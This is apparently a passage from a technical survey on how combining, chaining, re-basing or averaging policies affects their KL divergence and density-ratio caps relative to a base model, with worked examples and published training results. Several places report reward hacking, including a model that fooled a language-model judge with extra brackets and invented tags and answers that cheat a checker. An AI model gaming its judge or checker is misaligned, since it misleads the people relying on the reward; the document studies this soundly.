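- The geometric-mean construction is the product with equal powers. The sum before rescaling is the overlap a, which equals 1 − H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance.

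Their main theorem says that the minimum construction has a max-divergence of at most log(1/z) from each model, and that the geometric mean has a KL divergence of at most 2·log(1/a) from each. The first part holds because the rescaled minimum is never more than πi(x)/z. For the second, add the product's divergences from the two models:

KL(π‖π1) + KL(π‖π2) = 2·E_π[log(π/√(π1·π2))] = 2·log(1/a).

Neither divergence can be negative, so neither can exceed the sum.

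In their example, each model has memorized a different work and outputs it half the time. The rest of the time both follow the same ordinary distribution. Each memorized work has zero probability under the other model, so both constructions remove it and leave only the ordinary distribution. Here z and a are both 0.5, and the result is 1 bit from each model. (The paper calls its max-divergence bound loose by a factor of two here. That bound gives exactly 1 bit, and it is the KL bound that gives 2.)

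These theorems limit the combined policy's distance to the parts, but a budget limits its distance to π0. With caps, one bound follows from the other. If each part has a cap of c, the minimum construction is at most πi(x)/z, and so at most (c/z)·π0(x). KL divergences can't be combined like this because they don't satisfy the triangle inequality. In the red-and-blue example, the product is 4.6 nats from each part and each part is 0.91 nats from the base, yet the product is 27.6 nats from the base. The KL bound has to come from the inequality π(x) ≤ m(x)/a, as in the proof above. The same argument, with πi in place of m and z in place of a, shows that the minimum construction's divergence from the base is at most ln(1/z) + (B + 1/e)/z.

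The minimum construction has the safety advantage that any event is at most 1/z times as likely as it is under the safer part, however bad the other part is. But z is never larger than a, so this construction may have to rescale probabilities more.

Computing either construction for whole texts would mean summing over every possible text. Vyas and colleagues avoid this with rejection sampling. They draw outputs from any chosen model until one has a probability under that model of at most 2^k times its probability under each reference model. If they accept a fraction ν of draws, the distribution of accepted outputs has a max-divergence of at most k + log(1/ν) from every reference model. A smoother version accepts a draw x from π1 with probability min(1, π2(x)/π1(x)). It samples exactly from the minimum construction and needs 1/z draws on average.

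A developer could use π0 itself as the reference model. For any combined policy, the density ratio of the accepted outputs would then be at most 2^k/ν. But for the product of the two quantilizers, a threshold of 100 would reject every draw, and the sampler would run forever. The developer would have to let it stop without returning an output, as Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling does.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows that small overlaps undermine the copyright guarantee too. The bound depends on the prompt, and for some prompts it can be meaningless. Suppose the training method builds a lookup table, so that a model given a description of a work it has seen returns the work word for word. On that prompt, the model that saw the work gives it probability 1, and the other model gives it a tiny but positive probability. The work is then the only output with positive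 probability under both models, so rescaling raises its probability to 1, the same failure as in the million-outcome example.

Cohen also proves that a fixed k for every prompt is not enough, because each answer can leak up to k bits of the training data and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. The theorems use training methods designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

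### How much two trained models overlap

Vyas and colleagues measured their bounds on pairs of language models they had trained on separate parts of a large web-text dataset. They combined each pair one token at a time and averaged the bounds over text from the combined training data.

| | 125 million parameters | 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original models | 3.87 | 3.20 |
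| Loss with the minimum construction | 3.78 | 3.16 |
| Loss with the geometric mean | 3.70 | 3.13 |
| Bound per token, minimum construction | 0.508 (13% of entropy) | 0.228 (7%) |
| Divergence per token, geometric mean | 0.166 (4.5%) | 0.058 (1.7%) |

The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. An identity for geometric means explains this. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, extended to geometric means a result that was already familiar for averaged predictions. For any distribution ρ, such as the true distribution of text,

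KL(ρ‖π) = Σ wi·KL(ρ‖πi) − log(1/a).

The product's error is the average of its parts' errors minus log(1/a). The table's last row gives the larger of the product's two divergences from its parts. The average of the two is log(1/a), so the last row should be close to it. The identity therefore predicts that the product's loss will be lower than the average of its parts' losses by about 0.17 for the smaller pair and 0.06 for the larger pair. The measured differences were 0.17 and 0.07.

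Setting ρ to the base policy π0 shows that if every πi meets a budget on the reversed divergence, KL(π0‖πi), their product meets it too. This result mirrors the mixture identity, with the arguments of the divergence swapped. Quantilizers can never meet such a budget because their reversed divergence is infinite, and the budget would protect poorly against rare harms.

A divergence of 0.058 per token corresponds to an overlap of roughly 95%, but the overlap shrinks as the text gets longer. At 95% per token, the overlap for 500 tokens is 0.95^500, or about 7 × 10^−12, so the guarantee allows an event to become about 140 billion times as likely.

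This may be tolerable for copying, because the chance that a safe model happens to write a particular passage of, say, 500 tokens shrinks exponentially with the passage's length, much faster than the guarantee weakens. Vyas and colleagues make this argument and call it crude. It doesn't carry over to harms such as dangerous advice, which a model can give in many different wordings and which need not become rarer as texts get longer.

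Their image experiment also had a weak formal bound but worked well in practice. They added enough copies of two extra images to CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, to make up about 2% of the training data. A diffusion model trained on all of this data reproduced both images. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 500 bits removed 3.5% of its outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy. The threshold was easy to choose because the log ratios fell into two separate groups, with the copies in the higher one.

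A limit of 501 bits allows an output to become up to 2^501 times as likely. The researchers estimate that a typical picture of this kind has a probability of about 2^−7680, so the limit could still rule out exact copies. They also trained the models with the same random noise to make them more alike.

All of these models had the same design and learned from similar data. Policies trained for different rewards are more likely to differ, so these overlaps are probably larger than the overlap between a helpfulness policy and a harmlessness policy.

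### Products over many steps

In a task with several steps, multiplying the parts' probabilities at each step is different from multiplying their probabilities for whole trajectories. Suppose the base and both parts first go left or right with equal probability. On the right, both parts act like the base. On the left, they act as the two quantilizers that share one outcome in a million. Each part's trajectory divergence from the base is 2.3 nats.

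- The step-by-step product goes left half the time, because the parts agree about the first move. It then always picks the shared outcome. Its divergence is 6.9 nats.
- The whole-trajectory product goes left only once in 10,000 times, because trajectories on the left have almost no overlap. Its divergence is 0.69 nats.

The overlap of whole trajectories is 0.50005, so the overlap bound limits the divergence to 6.0 nats and the shared outcome's probability to one in 10,000. The step-by-step product exceeds both limits, which apply only to the whole-trajectory product.

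Work on combining value functions explains the difference. Let Qi(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s for task i, counting all future rewards and subtracting future KL costs, with β = 1. The value of a state is Vi(s) = log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Qi(s, a)), and the best policy is πi(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp(Qi(s, a) − Vi(s)). Averaging two tasks' Q functions and computing the value of a state gives

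log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(½Q1(s, a) + ½Q2(s, a)) = ½V1(s) + ½V2(s) − log(1/a(s)),

where a(s) is the parts' overlap in that state. The averaged Q functions assume that the next state is worth ½V1 + ½V2, but its value is lower by at least log(1/a(s)). More such losses follow at later steps. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the averaged Q functions never underestimate the true value for the averaged reward, and that the overestimate is at most a running total of these losses along the worst path. (Their lemma states each loss as twice this size, but their proof needs only half of that.) Two different deterministic policies have no overlap at all wherever they disagree, so the bound says nothing about them.

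Hunt and colleagues showed how to remove the error exactly. Define a correction C by

C(s, a) = −E[ log Σ √(π1(a′|s′)·π2(a′|s′))·exp(−C(s′, a′)) ],

where the expectation is over the next state s′ and the sum is over the next action a′. The true value for the averaged reward is then ½Q1 + ½Q2 − C. (Their version also discounts later steps.) This divergence correction makes an action less attractive if it leads to states where the parts disagree. In the left–right example, C is zero on the right and 9.2 on the left, which is why the corrected policy almost never goes left.

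When the environment adds no randomness, as in text generation, the corrected policy is exactly the whole-trajectory product, so the overlap bound applies. The learned correction also estimates the overlap. If the overlap is small, the corrected product can still be far from the base.

Simple averaging works well when the tasks are compatible. In Haarnoja and colleagues' simulated pushing tasks, policies built by averaging Q functions left the cylinder an average of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 units from three targets. Policies trained directly for the same targets left it 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 units away. Combining policies was less reliable with another learning method, which represents each policy as a single Gaussian, and left the cylinder 0.16, 0.02 and 0.43 units away. The real robot arm also used averaged Q functions, with no correction, when it stacked blocks around an obstacle in all ten trials.

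Hunt and colleagues designed tasks where averaging should fail. One place gives a reward of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, and a nearby place gives the reverse. A third place, further away, gives 0.75 for both, so its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.5 at each of the other two. Each task's policy moves toward the place with the highest reward for that task. Because those two places are close together, both policies favour the same first few moves. The uncorrected product follows those moves and ends up where the policies favour different ones.

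The corrected policy reached the shared place in a grid world and in simulations of a point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Simple averaging did poorly in all five. When the two goals were incompatible, the ant without the correction stopped somewhere between them, while the corrected ant performed as well as a method that follows whichever component policy has the higher expected value.

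Learning the correction C takes a lot of computation. Each pair of policies needs a new function that covers every weighting of the two rewards, and estimating the correction gets much harder with more than two policies. A simpler version learns C only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for weights b and 1 − b. This scaling would be exact for Gaussian policies with equal variances if the correction did not depend on the action. In the experiments, the simpler version did almost as well as the full correction except on the point mass.

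*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) extends the value bounds to many other ways of combining rewards, with an explicit base policy. If the new reward is the larger of two rewards at every step, its best value is at least the larger of the two old values. If the new reward is the smaller of the two at every step, its best value is at most the smaller old value. The paper also bounds how much value an agent loses by acting on the combined Q functions without further training.

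These bounds are on value, but some also limit divergence, because value is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base. When a new reward is always the larger of two old ones, its best policy has at least as high a value as part 1 has on its own task. The new policy's divergence can therefore exceed part 1's by at most the extra reward it earns, divided by β. If part 1 earns 0.9 on average, no trajectory can earn more than 1, and β is 0.1, the new policy's divergence is at most 1 nat larger than part 1's.

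Such a calculation requires accurate values, and good performance does not guarantee them. Adamczyk and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world and used the bounds to correct their value estimates in several ways. Penalizing violations of the bounds during training eliminated them fastest. Some agents had their estimates corrected only when they chose actions. These agents also earned high rewards, but their underlying estimates kept violating the bounds about as often as those of agents trained without correction.

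## Policies run in sequence, in parallel or on top of one another

An agent may take hundreds of steps, a company may run thousands of copies of it, and developers may train each version from the one before. KL divergences add and density-ratio caps multiply along a sequence of steps or across independent copies. Re-basing, which means measuring each new version's divergence from the previous version, is worse for KL budgets because a few small divergences can leave the final policy arbitrarily far from the original base.

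### The chain rule

As with the tokens of a text, the log ratio for a whole trajectory x1, …, xT is the sum of the log ratios at its steps. If ht is the history before step t, then

log( π(x1, …, xT) / π0(x1, …, xT) ) = Σt log( π(xt|ht) / π0(xt|ht) ).

Now average both sides over trajectories drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π‖π0). On the right, averaging over xt with the history fixed gives the divergence between the two policies' choices at that history. The result is the chain rule:

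KL(π‖π0) = Σt E_π[ KL( π(·|ht) ‖ π0(·|ht) ) ].

Six quantilizing steps at q = 0.1 therefore come to at most 6 × 2.3 = 13.8 nats.

The histories in the average come from the combined policy, which matters when different parts handle different stages. Suppose one part picks a delivery robot's route and another drives it. The base takes the cliff road on 1% of trips, and on that road it drives off the edge once in a trillion trips. The driving part always drives off the edge there and otherwise follows the base. Its divergence is ln 10¹² = 27.6 nats on the cliff road, but only 0.01 × 27.6 = 0.28 nats on average when the base picks the routes. The route-picking part always takes the cliff road, so its divergence is ln 100 = 4.6 nats. When the two parts run in sequence, the robot crashes on every trip, and the total divergence is 4.6 + 27.6 = 32.2 nats.

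If the route-picking part has a cap of c, it reaches each state at most c times as often as the base does. The sequence's divergence is then at most B1 + c·B2, where B1 is the route-picking part's divergence and B2 is the driving part's divergence on the base's routes. Here the bound is 4.6 + 100 × 0.276 = 32.2. If the route-picking part has only a KL budget, no such bound exists, because it can make a very rare road common while using little of that budget.

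Caps on the probability ratio don't have this problem. When the base picks the route, its route probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so a cap that the driving part meets in that test holds on every road the base ever takes. The reckless driver's cap would be a trillion. Two parts with caps c1 and c2 therefore have a cap of c1·c2 when run in sequence.

### Quantilizing each step or the whole plan

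If every step has a cap of 1/q, a trajectory of T steps has a cap of (1/q)^T. How much this matters depends on how many steps have to go wrong together.

Suppose a bank releases a fraudulent payment only if a clerk skips six checks in a row. The base policy imitates clerks, who skip each check 1% of the time, independently of the others. Skipping saves time, so the utility function ranks it highly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every check skips each one 10% of the time. The base policy therefore skips all six checks once in a trillion payments, and the quantilizer does so once in a million.

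The system could instead draw whole plans for the six checks, rank them by total time saved and sample from the top tenth. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the chance of skipping all six checks is at most 10^−11.

| Checks that must all fail | Base | Quantilizing each step at 0.1 | Quantilizing the whole plan at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
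| 2 | 10^−4 | 10^−2 | 10^−3 |
| 3 | 10^−6 | 10^−3 | 10^−5 |
| 6 | 10^−12 | 10^−6 | 10^−11 |

In this example, the step-by-step quantilizer takes more risk but skips no more checks. Plans with at least one skip have a total base probability of 5.9%, so they all fall in the top tenth, and the whole-plan quantilizer skips 0.6 checks per payment on average. The step-by-step quantilizer also skips an average of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. KL divergence ranks their risk in the wrong order, at 1.01 nats for the whole-plan version and 0.87 for the riskier step-by-step one.

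Designers may still prefer to quantilize step by step because it takes far less computation. Drawing about ten candidates at each of six steps takes 60 samples. A whole-plan quantilizer with the same worst-case cap has to choose from the top millionth of plans, which takes about a million samples. It also has to rank the plans before observing how the environment responds.

Harms that a single step can cause are much less of a problem. If each step causes harm with probability p under the base, quantilizing every step makes the total chance of harm at most T·p/q. The base's own chance is about T·p when p is small, so quantilizing multiplies the risk by at most about 1/q, however long the episode lasts. If p is one in a million and q is 0.1, a thousand steps cause harm at most 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the base.

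### Splitting one cap over several steps

A designer who wants a total cap of 100 over six steps can cap each step at 100^(1/6), or about 2.15, by quantilizing at q = 0.46. The clerk's chance of skipping all six checks is then at most 10^−10. Keeping the same total cap over 500 steps would require q = 0.991, so each step could discard only the worst 0.9% of the base's probability.

The total can be split unevenly across steps. Two steps at q = 0.1 and four that follow the base also give a total of 100. The system can choose the split as it goes, provided the caps along every possible trajectory multiply to no more than 100, because a trajectory's probability ratio can't exceed the product of its caps.

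Splitting a cap across steps loses some utility. Suppose that under the base policy, each of six steps adds a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so a plan averages 3. Quantilizing each step at 0.46 raises the average to 4.61. Quantilizing whole plans at 0.01 raises it to 4.81, with the same cap of 100 and divergence of 4.6 nats. The whole-plan average is higher because a poor step doesn't rule out an otherwise excellent plan.

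### The same arithmetic in differential privacy

In the basic form of differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If a system answers T questions under this limit, the factors multiply and the total limit becomes e^(Tε). This holds even if the questioner chooses each question after reading the earlier answers, as long as every answer stays within the limit, whatever the earlier questions and answers were.

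For many small steps, the advanced composition theorem from differential privacy gives a tighter bound on the total, if we accept a small probability δ that the total exceeds it.

1. At each step the log ratio lies between −ε and ε. Its average under the new policy is a KL divergence, and the R²/8 bound for log weights with a range of R = 2ε limits it to ε²/2.
2. The rest of the log ratio varies around that average, and over many steps the ups and downs partly cancel.
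3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total log ratio is therefore at most Tε²/2 + ε·√(2T·ln(1/δ)).
4. An event with base probability p then has probability at most δ plus p times the exponential of that total.

With 500 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^−12, the total is 1.7 nats, instead of the 5 nats obtained by multiplying ε by the number of steps. The probability of a one-in-a-trillion event then stays below 6.4 × 10^−12, whereas the 5-nat total only guarantees that it stays below 1.5 × 10^−10.

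This theorem doesn't apply to quantilizers, because their log ratios have no lower limit. When the cut falls between outcomes, the log ratio is the same for every outcome a quantilizer can choose, so no negative log ratios offset the positive ones. After 500 steps at q = 0.99, every trajectory the system can produce is about 150 times as likely as under the base. Over long episodes, the total log ratio tends to grow more slowly for policies that adjust probabilities slightly in both directions than for policies that cut off a tail.

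### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, worked out what a quantilizer should do in a finite Markov decision process. Such an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Kosoy's agent knows the environment and the reward R(s) for each state. Each state may also carry a nonnegative penalty P(s), but the agent knows only that the average penalty under the base policy is at most 1.

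Let Zπ(s) be the fraction of time that policy π spends in state s, with later time discounted, and let Z0(s) be the same fraction for the base policy. The "quantilal" policy maximizes average reward minus η times the average penalty, assuming the worst penalty function consistent with the agent's information.

The worst case has a simple form. The average penalty under π can't exceed the largest value of Zπ(s)/Z0(s), because no state contributes more than that multiple of what it contributes under the base. An adversary can reach this limit by placing the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. The quantilal policy therefore maximizes

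average reward − η · max_s Zπ(s)/Z0(s).

The bound caps the density ratio of state visits. If the agent could choose any visit frequencies, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, but real environments restrict which frequencies are possible.

Kosoy proved that at least one quantilal policy depends only on the current state and the time. With geometric discounting, where each later step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, at least one policy depends only on the state. Such a policy may have to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. Linear programming can compute it exactly in polynomial time, so planning this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The results assume a known, finite and fully observed environment, and Kosoy left unknown and partially observed environments to later work.

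The important assumption is that each penalty depends on a single state and that penalties add up over time. In the bank example, suppose the state records only the current check and whether the clerk skipped it. A policy that skips each check 10% of the time visits every "skipped" state ten times as often as the base, so its largest ratio is 10. But it skips all six checks a million times as often as the base.

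Adding a count of skipped checks to the state fixes this. "Six skipped" then becomes a separate state. The base reaches it once in a trillion payments, so a policy with a largest ratio of 10 reaches it at most ten times in a trillion. But the designer must either know which combinations are dangerous or record the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

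### Copies running in parallel

If n independent copies act at the same time, the joint probability of their outputs is a product, so the joint KL divergence is the sum of the copies' divergences and the joint cap is the product of their caps. A thousand independent quantilizers with q = 0.01 have a joint divergence of about 4,600 nats.

For harms that a single copy can cause, though, the expected harms add. If the base causes such a harm once in a million runs, each quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. A thousand copies then cause at most 0.1 harms on average, 100 times as many as a thousand copies of the base. Harms that need several copies to go wrong together are calculated in the same way as for the six checks.

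Copies of one system also tend to fail together, because they share errors and often inputs. Suppose a thousand trading agents read the same news. On one day in 10,000, the news leads the base to sell recklessly 1% of the time, and on other days it never does. Each copy of the base therefore sells recklessly once in a million days. If the agents are instead quantilizers with q = 0.01 that overrate reckless selling, all thousand may do it on such a day.

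Each quantilizer's average risk is then one in 10,000, exactly the 100-fold increase that its cap allows. On such a day, about ten of a thousand copies of the base would sell recklessly, but all thousand quantilizers do. If ten reckless sellers lose money and a thousand crash the market, the total harm is not the sum of the harm each copy would do alone, and the guarantee for each copy doesn't limit it. To keep the whole group within a joint cap of 100, each copy would have to use q = 0.995, which leaves very little optimization.

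Copies may also share random draws, for instance by using the same random seed. The joint divergence is then the sum of the copies' own divergences plus their total correlation, which is the divergence of their joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. For example, ten copies of a base that is uniform over a million outcomes each have zero divergence from it, so checking them separately would show no difference. But if all ten use the same draw, they always produce the same outcome, and their joint distribution is 124 nats from that of ten independent copies.

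### Re-basing

Suppose developers train π1 from π0 and then π2 from π1, and measure each policy only against the one before. Splitting the log ratio gives

KL(π2‖π0) = KL(π2‖π1) + E_π2[ log(π1/π0) ].

The last term averages the same log ratio as KL(π1‖π0), but under π2 instead of π1. If π1 makes an outcome much more likely than π0 does but still rarely produces it, that outcome adds little to KL(π1‖π0). If π2 then produces it often, its large log ratio adds much more to the last term.

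For example, suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. The first stage raises it to 0.0215 and the second to 0.5, and each scales the probabilities of all other outcomes proportionally. The stages have divergences of 0.19 and 1.24 nats, but the final policy is 6.2 nats from the base. If the event had started at 10^−30, two stages of 1.22 nats each could have ended 32 nats from the base. The gap grows without limit as the event gets rarer, so no function of the stage budgets bounds the final policy's divergence from the base.

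Smaller stages don't prevent this. The table shows the probability of the same one-in-a-million event when each round raises it as far as its limit of 0.1 nats allows.

| Round | Probability of the event | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 8.5 |

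The five rounds have a combined budget of 0.5 nats. A single policy with that budget against the original base could raise the event's probability to only about 5%.

Caps do combine across stages, by multiplication. If π1 is at most c1 times π0 and π2 is at most c2 times π1, then π2 is at most c1·c2 times π0. In the two-stage example the caps are 21,500 and 23.3, and their product is 500,000, which is the factor by which the event's probability rose. If every stage but the last has a cap, the total KL divergence is at most the last stage's divergence plus the logs of the earlier caps.

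With a fixed penalty instead of a budget, each round of re-basing multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the ideal policy is proportional to π0·exp(k·r/β). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and point out that a single stage with the penalty reduced to β/k has the same optimum. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the same relation. Multiplying k identical policies at full power would also produce this policy.

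*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls this "accumulated tilting" and warns that it leads to reward hacking when the reward is imperfect. Updating the reference gradually, as a running average of recent policies, slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it.

Adding a second penalty that always refers to the original base keeps the policy from drifting without limit. If each round also subtracts γ·KL(π‖π0), and the previous policy has a log weight of w relative to the base, the new log weight is (β·w + r)/(β + γ). Over repeated rounds, the log weight converges to r/γ, the optimum for a single stage with penalty γ. In the image experiments, adding a penalty toward the initial model to a method with a moving reference reduced reward hacking, such as plain white backgrounds, and kept the reward high.

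Rewards that are only 0 or 1 are a special case. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ideal policy keeps the reference's ratios between equally rewarded outputs, and that further rounds of multiplication keep them too. If the base passes a checker 10% of the time on some prompt, endless re-basing leads to the base restricted to passing answers. Each passing answer becomes 10 times as likely as under the base, so the cap is 10 and the KL divergence from the base is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If one in 10,000 of the base's passing answers cheats the checker, the same share still cheats after re-basing. These results describe exact optimization on one prompt at a time. Real training changes parameters that all prompts share, which the paper argues can both suppress and amplify cheating.

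### Do developers reset the reference?

Several published training recipes replace the reference policy during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model over eight successive runs, with at least three hard resets of both the reference and the optimizer's internal state. They found that the KL term came to dominate the objective as training went on, so the policy almost stopped changing. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off.

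The penalties in these recipes were small even between resets, with coefficients of 0.001 for DeepSeek and 0.0001 for NVIDIA. With a reward of 0 or 1, a coefficient of 0.001 gives a correct answer a log weight of 1,000. With or without resets, the ideal policy would then almost always answer correctly on any question the base sometimes gets right. A penalty this weak mainly slows and steadies training, and the final distance from the base depends on when training stops.

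Resets now have theoretical support. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the base policy finds the best answer at least about one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training first makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially long to recover it. Penalizing movement away from the base policy doesn't help, because any penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to prevent this collapse.

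Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, and the rounds together still reach the optimum. This is a drawback for a developer who wants a fixed KL budget, because the method works by letting the policy move as far from the base as is needed to maximize the reward. The theory assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with an imperfect reward. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward model, and scored the summaries with a stronger "gold" model that stood in for true quality. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 70% for a smaller one. They made almost no difference for one of the four models (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with).

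With resets, the proxy reward roughly matched that of the single-stage run with the correspondingly weaker penalty, as the β/k formula predicts. The gold score was clearly higher with resets, which the formula can't explain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training dynamics, since long rounds seem to produce policies for which small changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. These results concern average quality, which can improve while a rare harm becomes much more common.

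Other developers drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

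Dropping the penalty is probably safer when a program can check the answers exactly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using either a rule-based checker or a language model to judge its answers. With the checker, the model reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With the language model as judge, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but ended at 55.5% with one. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags.

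Even with a perfect checker, removing the penalty makes every policy that always passes equally good, including one that gives the same unusual answer every time. Resets avoid this problem in the ideal case. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that, in small models trained from scratch with sparse rewards, removing a penalty toward the policy that had generated the latest data made training collapse. That penalty steadies each update but doesn't keep the policy close to any fixed reference, because its own reference moves continually.

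Some practitioners still advise a fixed reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which reward rises steadily while divergence from the reference climbs and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a stronger penalty or an earlier stop, and warns that refreshing the reference makes it a weaker anchor to the base model's abilities.

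Even with a fixed reference, the widely used GRPO algorithm penalizes only the average divergence per token, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes. An average of 0.01 nats per token would add up to 328 nats over an answer of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length in the DeepSeek-R1 run.

Later training stages can replace the reference in less obvious ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained more than ten specialist models, then trained a single student to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. This measures the student against the specialists instead of the original base. On any prompt where several specialists have weight, the student that minimizes the sum is their rescaled weighted geometric mean, which can be far from the base even if every specialist is close to the base.

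## Combined language models: what has been measured

Developers combine language models in two main ways. They run several models and multiply their probabilities for each next token, or they average the models' weights (the numbers inside the networks) to make one new model. Multiplying works with any models that share a vocabulary, but every model has to run for every token. An averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one, but the original models must have the same architecture and the same starting weights.

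Neither method stays within a KL budget in general. Most published experiments measure the combined model's reward but not its divergence from the base model.

### Multiplying one token at a time

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging two models' logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Developers do this one token at a time because rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would require summing over every possible text.

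The shortcut changes the result. Suppose a combined model answers a question about headaches in two words, and each of its component models recommends either morphine or one other painkiller, which differs between components.

| Text | Base | Part 1 | Part 2 | Whole-text product | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask someone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Take aspirin | 0.2475 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
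| Take ibuprofen | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Take morphine | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Both parts give the first word the same probabilities, so the token-by-token product starts with "Take" half the time. "Morphine" always follows, because it is the only next word with nonzero probability under both parts. Morphine stays rare in the whole-text product, which divides every text's geometric mean by the same number, 0.505. The token-by-token product instead divides by the parts' overlap after each prefix, which is 1 after "Ask" but 0.01 after "Take". This favours texts that pass through points where the parts differ. The KL divergence from the base is 0.34 nats for each part, 0.68 for the whole-text product and 2.3 for the token-by-token product.

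Even combining a policy with the base can increase its KL divergence from the base. Suppose a policy writes "Ask someone" 99% of the time and "Take morphine" 1% of the time. Averaging its logits with the base's gives "Take" a probability of 9.1%, and morphine always follows. The combination recommends morphine more often than either the policy (1%) or the base (0.5%), and its divergence is 0.81 nats, compared with the policy's 0.68. This can't happen when the two are combined over whole texts rather than token by token, because weakening a reward always brings the ideal policy closer to the base.

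Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on a toy summarization task, where a small model earned reward for summaries with lengths between 40 and 50. They varied the training strength by combining logits, and also retrained the model at each strength. The two approaches produced similar rewards and similar spreads of lengths. This is good evidence that the shortcut reproduces typical behaviour, but comparing lengths would not detect a rare text that had become common.

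More recent methods use the same arithmetic. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps, and multiplies the densities at each step because the product for finished images is intractable. *LAPO* (2026) averages a model's logits with those of a reference model during training, instead of using a KL penalty. But a fixed averaging weight doesn't limit the KL divergence from the reference. If the reference has a weight of one half, training can double the change in the model's own logits and produce the same combined policy as it would without averaging.

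### Why averaging weights has no general bound

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trained one copy of a model for each of several rewards and averaged the copies' weights. Users could then choose how much each reward counted without further training.

Limiting each part's divergence from the base doesn't limit the divergence of the model made by averaging their weights. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, that are both 0 in the base, and it adds u × v to the logit of one text that has a base probability of one in a million. One part changes u to 10 and the other changes v to 10. The product is still 0 in each part, so both behave exactly like the base and have zero divergence. In the average, u and v are both 5, which adds 25 to the logit. The averaged model produces the text about 99.999% of the time, and its divergence from the base is 13.8 nats.

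Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in the attention layers of real language models. Each attention layer multiplies two matrices, so flipping the sign of both does not change the layer's output. But averaging a flipped copy with an unflipped one reduces both matrices to zero. Shi and colleagues also prove that the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards does not always lie on the line between the model weights of the policies being combined.

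The argument for averaging weights assumes that training moves them only slightly. The network's output is then nearly a linear function of the weights, so averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the outputs. Rame and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models being averaged. In the example above, weight changes of 0.1 instead of 10 would add only 0.0025 to the logit.

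In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) assume that averaging models' weights amounts to averaging their probabilities. The combined model would then be a mixture, and its KL divergence could not exceed the weighted average of the individual models' divergences.

That argument has two gaps. First, if the logits change linearly with the weights, averaging the weights gives a product, not a mixture. This happens exactly when the parts differ only in a final linear layer, as Shi and colleagues point out, so such an average can fail in every way that a token-by-token product can. Second, even if averaging the weights did average the next-token probabilities, the result would be a mixture redrawn at every step, which can exceed a KL budget for the whole text.

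For very small changes the conclusion still holds. The divergence of a model whose weights have changed by δ is then approximately

½ · δᵀFδ,

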